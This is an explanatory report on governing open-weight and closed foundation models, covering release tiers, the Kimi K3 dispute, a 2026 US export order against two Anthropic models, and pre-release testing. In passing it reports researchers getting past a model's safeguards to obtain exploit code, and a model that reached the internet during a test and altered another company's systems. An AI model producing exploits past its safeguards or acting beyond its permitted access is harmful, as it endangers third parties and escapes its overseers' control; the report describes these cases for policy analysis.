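# Governing open and closed foundation models

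## Open and closed models, and what changes when weights are published

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on a broad range of text, images or other data and that people can use for many purposes. Chatbots, coding assistants and translation tools mostly run on such models. A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, while developers of closed models keep the weights private and let people use the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface. Governments have to decide whether the same rules can fit both, a question that split the American technology industry in the summer of 2026.

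### How models are made, adapted and passed on

Training begins with random weights. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and a program slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have improved the prediction, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. A common estimate is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, the largest of Meta's original LLaMA models, with 65 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold.

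Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that over 100 experts helped to prepare. Few organisations can pay that, so most start from a model that somebody else trained, called the base model. Fine-tuning continues the training of a base model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as legal drafts or sentences in a minority language, and costs far less than training a new model. Anyone who fine-tunes a base model, merges it with another or compresses it to run on cheaper hardware produces a derivative model.

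Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It requires only those outputs, so it also works on closed models, whose weights customers never hold. A competitor can copy some of a closed model's abilities by asking it enough questions, usually through a programming interface, or API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's computers and receive the replies.

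An open-weight model often passes through several organisations before it reaches its users. The developer uploads the weights to a model hub, such as Hugging Face, where people publish and download models. The developer usually adds a model card, a document describing the model's development, performance and limits. According to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), model cards typically contain too little information to replicate the model. Many developers also attach an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. Downstream developers then adapt the model or build products on it, and those without suitable hardware can pay a company called an inference host to run it for them. All these organisations, along with the suppliers of data and chips, make up the AI supply chain.

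### The range of release options

Developers have at least seven choices, which Bengio and colleagues set out by adapting a scheme by the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani. The table below follows theirs and gives one example of each. The example in the last row comes from the first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

| What the developer offers | What an outsider can do | Example |
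| --- | --- | --- |
| No access | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| API access | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's terms | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Weights | Download, run and modify the model | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) |
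| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study the training, within the licence's limits | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights, data and code, without use restrictions | The same, for any purpose | GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) |

The first four rows are closed and the rest are open. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-5 changes how it behaves, but OpenAI still holds the weights. BLOOM and GPT-NeoX are both fully open because their weights, training data and code are public, but they have different licences.

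A real release can fit more than one row. The Swiss developers of *Apertus 1.5* (2026) released their weights and code under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, and trained only on datasets that others can obtain. But they also gate the download and maintain an acceptable use policy. Cases like this lend support to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy and argues that risks and benefits depend on exactly which components are released. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) still uses the dichotomy, calling it "reductive, but useful", and separates open from closed models by whether their weights are published.

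The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Degrees of openness matter a good deal for how much outsiders can learn about a model, since that depends on everything the developer releases. But whether the developer can still control the model depends almost entirely on who has the weights.

### Why most "open-source" models are only open-weight

People often call any model they can download "open source." GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) explains why open-weight models fall short of open source, but its photo caption describes the Chinese model Kimi K3 as the world's largest open-source model.

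The stricter usage comes from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Its Open Source AI Definition, which it published in 2024, requires four freedoms. Anyone must be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. In software, those freedoms depend on having the source code. For a trained model the definition asks for more:

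- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings;
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

An open-weight release usually supplies the parameters and little else. Recipients can fine-tune the model, but they cannot remove a faulty dataset and rerun the training, or trace a bias to the stage where it entered. The Open Source Initiative considers such releases a step beyond closed models, but says they still leave outsiders unable to replicate or properly audit the work.

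Volunteers tried the definition on existing models before its release. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. Several of the models that passed came from research groups, while all those that failed came from companies with products to sell. These results have no official standing, and the models are now old.

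The definition lets a developer withhold training data that it cannot lawfully share, such as medical records, if it describes the data in detail, so a model can satisfy the definition without being fully open. Some critics want the definition to require all the data, because nobody can fully reproduce a model without it. The Open Source Initiative replies that this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained on open data. The definition also requires that people be free to use the system for any purpose, which rules out licences that forbid particular uses, even plainly harmful ones. A developer that wants to restrict misuse by contract therefore has to give up the open-source label.

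### What the developer gives up and what users gain

The developer of a closed model runs the copies that its customers use, or has an agreement with whoever does. It can watch for misuse, close accounts, correct a fault for everyone at once, and retire the model. If the developer publishes the weights, it loses all four powers over any copy on someone else's machine.

Monitoring is the first control lost when a model's weights are published. Neither the developer nor anyone else can see what people do with the model on their own computers. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy, but added that much of this use was hard to track. Because the developer can't see who is using the model, it also can't bar anyone from using it.

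The maker of a closed model can send a fix to every user, but Bengio and colleagues point out that an open-weight developer cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt its updates, and that downstream developers inherit the base model's flaws. Users of an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks.

Published weights are almost impossible to withdraw. Hugging Face can delete a model from its site, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Deletion does little to stop a determined one, who needs only one copy that someone stored or re-uploaded beforehand.

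These losses are real, but they are less complete for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, which is heavy but common compression, they fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary personal computer has. Many people who use such a model will go through an inference host, which can log requests and close accounts much as a closed developer does. Some of the control that the developer gives up therefore passes to other companies, whether or not they want it or any rule requires them to use it.

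Publishing a model's weights can give users more privacy, because a hospital or law firm can run the model on its own machines without sending sensitive data to a third party. Researchers can examine the weights directly, test for vulnerabilities and try repairs without the developer's permission. Downstream developers can adapt the model to a language or profession that its maker had no commercial reason to serve. This matters most to developers who could never afford to train a model themselves.

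Users who have downloaded an open-weight model can also keep using it even if its developer withdraws it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. No order to a developer could have disabled weights already stored on customers' own servers. For the same reason, a developer cannot recall an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous. How much this matters depends on the marginal risk of the release, meaning the risk it adds to what closed models and existing tools already make possible.

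### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

Concern about publishing weights is older than ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version, citing fears of malicious use. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted a link to the files on the internet forum 4chan, which made them available to anyone. Meta let the public download its successor, Llama 2, that July. Chinese developers became prominent in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues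 estimated the capability lag, the time the best open-weight models take to match closed models, at less than a year.

Kimi K3 turned this history into a political dispute. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched the model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 had tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking of Arena, a site that compares models by users' votes, at prices well below those of the leading American models. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling an American model (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). Moonshot denied it, and GZERO Media found several AI researchers who doubted that the accusation was technically plausible. US officials reportedly considered adding Chinese laboratories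 to the Entity List, which would cut off American access to their models without a government licence. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes milder options then under discussion, including procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) noted that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. By mid-October the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the list in response to the distillation allegations, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, was still urging Congress to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

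There are three main positions in this dispute. Nvidia and Microsoft, which sell the chips and cloud computing that open models run on, were among the signers of a July 2026 letter asking Washington to protect open release. They argued that it spreads access, strengthens competition and improves security. Anthropic, which earns its money from closed models, opposes a ban on open-weight models but wants mandatory safety testing for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. A third group wants to govern the whole supply chain. They argue that rules for a few large developers miss much of what happens to a model after its release, and that the organisations that adapt, host and deploy it should have duties too.

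## The case for protecting open release

The fullest statement of this view is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that Nvidia and Microsoft signed in July 2026. The signatories think AI can follow the same path as open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and runs in many US government systems. They believe American leadership depends less on owning the best model than on getting AI into the country's factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms.

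### What the signatories argue and ask for

Published weights let a start-up, university or public agency build on an advanced model without training one. These organisations can also run small, specialised models for routine work and pay a leading developer's prices only when a problem needs the most capable model.

The signatories also expect open weights to strengthen competition between model developers. Companies that sell chips, cloud computing and applications would have to compete too, because customers could take their model elsewhere. Customers would also have more control over their own systems. A company with its own copy of a model can keep its data in-house, adapt the model, keep any improvements it makes and move the model to another supplier.

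On security, the signatories say that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. They also think relying on a few closed providers is risky, because closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If much of the economy depends on a handful of these models, each becomes a single point of failure.

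The letter's signatories concede that, once released, "the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They call these risks "real and distinct" but say that prohibiting open weights is the wrong response.

They want the government to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. They also ask it to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They argue that distillation should stay legal as a general technique, and that narrower legal and commercial measures should target anyone who unlawfully extracts value from a closed model.

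### Who signed and who did not

The first version had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

Press counts of the signatories differ because companies kept signing. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 companies on 2 August, and Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 on 3 August. Microsoft's list includes Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic or the Chinese developers whose models were at the centre of the dispute (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai).

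Many signatories would profit from what they recommend. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to anyone who wants to run a model, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and Together AI and Fireworks AI host open models for paying customers. It is less clear whether OpenAI and Google would profit, since both earn money from closed models that open ones could undercut. But both publish some smaller models, and signing the letter did not oblige them to publish anything else.

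Anthropic's refusal doesn't mean it supports a ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a blog post, calling less capable open models "a public good" and saying that stopping American companies from using Chinese ones would do little against hostile governments. Anthropic does have a commercial reason to want limits on the most capable open models, which compete with its own.

### How rules could favour closed developers

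*Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, published by the think tank Brookings on 10 August 2026, argues that domestic rules penalising open-weight models would give closed ones an advantage in the United States and leave other countries to lead in open models. A small group of closed providers could then gain enough influence over regulators to secure policies that keep new competitors out.

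A rule can burden open developers more than closed ones without mentioning openness. Suppose a law required every developer to monitor how people use its model and to withdraw the model on request. OpenAI or Anthropic could comply at some expense, but the developer of an open-weight model could not comply once people had downloaded it. Even a rule that both kinds of developer could follow might burden open ones more because, as Brookings notes, investors have put far less money into open-weight companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic.

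Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) applies similar reasoning to Amodei's proposal for mandatory third-party testing. It argues that the requirement would cost Anthropic little extra, because the company already pays for extensive testing, while start-ups, universities and open-source groups would face a new expense. The point about Anthropic's incentives is fair, but the prediction about other developers is weaker, because the proposal covers only models above a compute threshold, and few universities or small companies train anything that large.

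Brookings argues most persuasively against bans. It compares a ban on Chinese open models with the steep US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less choice at home while Chinese manufacturers took over markets abroad. The comparison may understate the problem, since customs officers can stop a car at the border but not a file already on thousands of computers. Brookings says much less about milder rules, such as a duty to test a model before publishing it. Whether such a rule "penalises" open models depends on what it costs and whom it covers.

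### The June 2026 order as a test of dependence

Six weeks before the letter, customers of Anthropic, a closed provider, lost access to its two best models in a single evening. Anthropic had launched the two, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both were built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence.

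At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received the order that led it to disable both models worldwide. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban on access by foreign nationals included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The government did not publish the order, but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the most likely legal basis as a 2018 export law that lets the department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters to companies exporting chips to China, but Just Security called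 the breadth of this one unprecedented.

A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, prompted the order. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it is right, the order withheld capabilities that customers could easily get elsewhere.

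On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, around 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks proactively. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

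The episode supports the signatories' warning about dependence. Customers lost access without notice and through no fault of their own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had set back the cyber capabilities of American allies. According to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), the episode shows American developers that the government can suspend their flagship products with little warning.

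But the practical damage was probably limited. The two models had been on the market for three days, so few customers could have come to rely on them, and those who had could go back to an older Anthropic model or switch to a competitor. Contracts with two closed providers would have protected a customer against this particular order almost as well as open weights. Open weights also give less protection to customers without suitable hardware, who depend on an inference host. A government can send orders to hosts too, although the customer can then look for another host.

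The episode also supports the case for closed models. Anthropic could withdraw a model, add a safeguard and return the repaired version to every user in less than three weeks. The evidence for withdrawing it seems to have been thin, but this central control would have been valuable if the flaw had been more serious, and nobody has it over published weights.

### Whether open models increase competition

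The economic argument is that open-weight models limit what closed providers can charge. Alderson writes in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that he would pay ten times today's prices without hesitation, and he expects that a few dominant firms would try to charge customers that difference if there were no open alternative. He adds that this fear may prove unwarranted, because better hardware could make it easier to train a good enough model.

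Prices after the release of DeepSeek R1 fit this argument. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. DeepSeek could not easily have raised its price later, because anyone could host R1 and charge little more than the cost of renting the chips.

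Kimi K3's low price per token was partly offset by the many more tokens it used to reach an answer. Running a standard set of benchmark tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Fable 5, but only $712 with GLM-5.2, an older and somewhat weaker open-weight model from Z.ai. K3 was also the slowest of the six models Taboga compared. Publishing weights therefore doesn't make a model cheap to use, although it lets other companies try to run it more cheaply.

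Bond markets offer indirect evidence. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines how yields on US government bonds (the annual return investors receive) moved around 23 open and 24 closed model releases from late 2022 to 2025. Long-term yields partly reflect expectations about the economy. If people expect much faster growth, for example, they have less reason to save, and yields tend to rise.

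Björkegren estimated the average daily change in yields from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, separately for open and closed models, and added up the daily changes. The method accounted for the general trend in yields and for overlapping effects from releases close together. The results for 30-year bonds are below. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, and a p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the releases had no effect.

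| Releases | Change in 30-year yield | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed models | Down 13–18 basis points | 0.01 or below |
| Open models | Up 11–15 basis points | 0.04–0.08 |
| Difference between the two | 27–30 basis points | Below 0.01 |

The gap did not seem to come from how good the models were, how far they trailed the best available model, or whether the open ones were Chinese. Corporate bonds behaved similarly. The rise after open releases was less certain than the fall after closed ones, and in some checks it was hard to distinguish from the general trend.

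This finding is interesting, but it does not measure competition. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, or they may expect more companies to borrow money to build their own systems. Björkegren also considers another interpretation, that yields rise because investors see a higher chance of extraordinary abundance or catastrophe. The sample is small, and a causal reading requires release dates to be unrelated to anything else that moves the bond market. Björkegren also discloses a fellowship with Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, which matters because Microsoft is campaigning for open release.

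Björkegren cites more direct evidence from other economists. Two 2025 papers, one by Mert Demirer and colleagues and the other by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, found that open-weight models cost 70–90% less to use than closed models of similar ability. Demirer and colleagues also found that the market shares of open and closed models on one marketplace shifted with their relative prices and capabilities, which suggests that customers there treat the two as substitutes.

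Closed models still account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, according to research cited in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Taboga argues that this is because customers usually buy a complete service, with support, integration and a supplier they trust, so free weights replace only part of what they pay for. When K3 came out, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it could not serve everyone who wanted the model.

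But the revenue figure is a poor measure of competitive pressure, because people who run a model on their own computers pay its developer nothing, and an open model can hold down a closed provider's prices even if no customer leaves. On balance, the evidence supports a modest version of the signatories' claim. Open models give buyers a cheaper alternative for many tasks, but they have not displaced the leading closed providers.

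### The objection that open models still depend on a few firms

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West raised a more basic objection in a 2023 working paper, *Open (For Business)*, and again in *Nature* in 2024. They argue publishing weights does little to spread power, because running and adapting models still requires chips, cloud services and software tools that a few companies control. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes a passage in which they say AI, unlike ordinary software, depends on "specialized and costly resources" held by a few large technology companies. An Aalborg University course page on the working paper lists two further obstacles: the cost of preparing data, and companies' use of the word "open" for their own ends.

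Market data from 2025 support part of this. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, measures concentration with an index that appears to be the one competition authorities commonly use. The index squares each company's percentage market share and adds the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

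| Layer | Leading firms | Concentration index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | 4,174 |
| Chip-design software | Top three, 74% | 2,030 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Top three, 63% | 1,410 |

The signatories' claim that open weights create competition in chips is the least convincing part of their economic case. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can choose between many cloud companies and hosts, but nearly all of them need chips that pass through the same few factories. Demand for chips also rises as more people run their own models, which benefits Nvidia whether or not it faces more competitors.

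Free tools can also draw customers to a company's paid products. For example, *Openness in AI and downstream governance* describes Google's TensorFlow, free software for building AI models, as drawing customers to Google's own AI hardware.

Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024) accepts most of this diagnosis but not the conclusion that openness is of little use. Open Future, a European organisation that campaigns for a digital commons, argues that openness can both challenge and reinforce concentrated power. It proposes keeping openness and supplementing it with public investment in computing power for open-source research and in trustworthy shared datasets. The July letter's signatories make a similar call for wider access to computing and shared training assets, and so in effect concede that published weights are not enough.

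The reply refutes the claim that openness achieves nothing. A company that needs both Nvidia's chips and OpenAI's permission depends on two suppliers. Open weights remove its dependence on OpenAI, which could cut it off more quickly than Nvidia could, because chips it has already bought keep working after a disagreement with the manufacturer. The objection still limits what the signatories can promise. Protecting open release may prevent a few developers from controlling access to models, but without other measures it will not change who controls most of the industry's physical infrastructure.

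### What happens if a published model proves dangerous

The letter has no plan for a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. Its signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms." That can work for closed models, because the developer can still act once a harm comes to light, but with an open-weight model it may be too late by then.

Supporters of open release respond to concerns about misuse mainly by arguing that defenders will have the same model. This helps when defenders can find and fix a weakness before someone exploits it, as they sometimes can in software. It helps less against harms that can't be fixed quickly, and even in software, many organisations are slow to install updates.

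The request to avoid "premature" restrictions implies that some restriction might be justified later, but the signatories don't say what evidence would show that the time had come or who should decide. Nobody has agreed on such a test for closed models either, as the confusion over Fable 5 showed. The lack of a test matters more for open models, though, because a mistaken decision to publish is much harder to correct.

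After a dangerous release, model hubs could still delete the model, inference hosts could refuse to run it, and cloud companies could close the accounts of customers who misuse it. Hugging Face, Together AI, Fireworks AI, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the letter and could do some of this, but the letter does not commit them to any of it.

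## The case for testing powerful models before release

Some companies and researchers want to identify dangerous models before anyone publishes them. Their argument has three premises:

- Some abilities of AI models could help people cause severe harm.
- Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them.
- Tests can reveal dangerous abilities before release.

Supporters of pre-release testing conclude that developers should test every sufficiently capable model before releasing it, whether open or closed. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues gave an early version of this view in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They argued that some future models would be too risky to publish, at least at first, and that developers should rigorously assess the risks before deciding whether to publish.

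### How well the premises support the conclusion

The clearest example of severe harm comes from biology. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defending against such a virus would take years even if everything went well.

Hardly anyone disputes that publishing a model's weights is permanent. This is a stronger reason to test open models before release than closed ones, because developers can still withdraw a closed model if later tests go badly.

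The case for testing closed models before release depends on the harm they could do before anyone withdraws them. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During a cybersecurity test, the model reached the internet through a configuration error and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after it started selling access to the model. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should excuse the new model from testing.

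The premise about tests is the weakest, because a test can show that a model has an ability, but a model that fails may still have it. Results can still correct a mistaken impression. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when US and British government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, it achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off.

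### Amodei's concerns and proposals

Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. This danger does not depend on whether the models are open. He thinks the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret for the Chinese army and security services.

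His secondary concern is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they act against their developers' intentions. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier in these respects because they are hard to safeguard and monitor.

Barring US businesses from using Chinese models would address neither concern. An attacker is unlikely to be a legitimate American business, and the ban would not stop anyone else from downloading the weights. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, and Anthropic is one of them, but he says this has never been his goal.

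He supports three other measures:

- keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China;
- acting against large-scale distillation of American models;
- requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

The pre-release tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks. Amodei welcomes industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He does not specify in the statement how capable a model must be to need testing, or what should happen to one that fails.

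Amodei agrees with much of the July letter but doubts its claim that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely and wants testing to settle the question. Laboratory tests can measure how well a model finds or exploits a flaw, but that settles only part of the question, because who benefits more also depends on how quickly hospitals, companies and governments repair their systems.

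### The dispute over distillation

Distillation takes much less computation than training a model from scratch. Amodei argues that it therefore lets Chinese companies build better models than their limited supply of chips would otherwise allow. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the leading American models, but not ahead of them. Anthropic has a direct commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models.

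On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies widened the dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 by accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

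The Chinese officials are right that distillation is common, and it is not in itself illegal. The American complaint is about companies that extract outputs on a huge scale to build competing models, a practice that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict. Amodei and the July letter's signatories largely agree on the remedy. Both want targeted legal and commercial measures that keep distillation lawful.

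The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Z.ai's account of its model GLM-5.3 fits the second view better. The company attributes the model's gains to extra training on practice tasks, and in the company's own tests it was slightly better than the leading American models at finding software flaws. Copying alone would not easily explain that result, though Z.ai has an obvious reason to stress its own work.

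Distillation also complicates any testing rule. A closed model might pass because its safeguards work well, and a competitor could then use its outputs to train a model without those safeguards. Regulators would have to test the new model separately.

### Matching access to risk

Testing is of little use unless the results affect who can get the model. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a tiered system in which developers give more access to a model as the evidence of its safety grows. They describe four levels of access.

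| Access | Who gets it | When it would apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open download | Anyone | Most models, after a risk assessment |
| Verified download | Vetted researchers who meet security standards | Models above a risk threshold with clear scientific benefits |
| Sandbox | Researchers and developers, who use the model without holding its weights | Models that are useful to study but too risky to hand over |
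| No release | Nobody outside the developer | Models that nobody can release safely |

Government AI safety institutes would set the risk thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. Developers would assess their models against those standards and run the access programmes. They might also have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough for a particular release. Özcan and colleagues do not give any single body the final decision.

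A developer could move a model to a more open tier later if it showed that the risks were under control, or if better ways of tracing copies made release safer. Because people would keep the copies they had downloaded, the developer could not reverse that move, so a developer in doubt should start with the more restrictive tier.

Each developer currently applies its own standard. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published an update to R1 that, according to Özcan and colleagues, later outperformed Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure help with weapons, so they do not show that R1 was dangerous, but no common standard required DeepSeek to check whether it was.

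Verified download is the weakest part of the scheme. Meta tried something similar with the original LLaMA, and the weights soon leaked. A sandbox is more secure, but researchers who use one lose the direct access to weights that makes open models useful to them.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the law to ban any model that fails its safety review. He thinks such a ban could be enforced, despite the common objection that it couldn't. Most people get open-weight models from hubs such as Hugging Face or run them on rented computers, and the government can give orders to American hubs and cloud companies. Some copies would survive, but he expects that driving them underground would deter ordinary companies and users.

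He is probably right about ordinary users, but a determined attacker would have other options. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that a moderately compressed copy of that model takes up 467 gigabytes, which a desktop computer costing a little over €10,000 could just about load. A small group could therefore run it without a cloud company's help. A ban would work far better if it took effect before the model was released, provided the developer obeyed it.

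### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai tried a voluntary form of staged release, announcing GLM-5.3 but holding back the weights. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, explains that the model's cyber abilities "developed faster than we expected" during training. Z.ai publishes weights and also sells access to its models, so it benefits from both wide use and a reputation for care.

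Z.ai promised to publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Subscribers and API customers could also use the model on Z.ai's computers before the weights came out. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, exactly two weeks after the announcement.

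Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety, told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of model weights. OpenAI had given that reason for delaying GPT-2 in 2019 and its gpt-oss models in 2025.

The published results for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 mostly concern its capabilities. Z.ai tested the model with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms, and the trials found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). The trials showed that the model could help defenders, but not whether its safeguards would stop an attacker.

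It is much less clear what changed during the two weeks. At the launch, Z.ai described three kinds of protection: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights, so someone who runs their own copy can leave out the screening and monitoring.

When Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, the company's Li Zixuan said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The model card does not report what the evaluation found or what Z.ai changed as a result. It lists the same scores on three cyber benchmarks that Z.ai had announced on 14 August, so either the extra work left those abilities intact or Z.ai did not measure them again. Cornelißen concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

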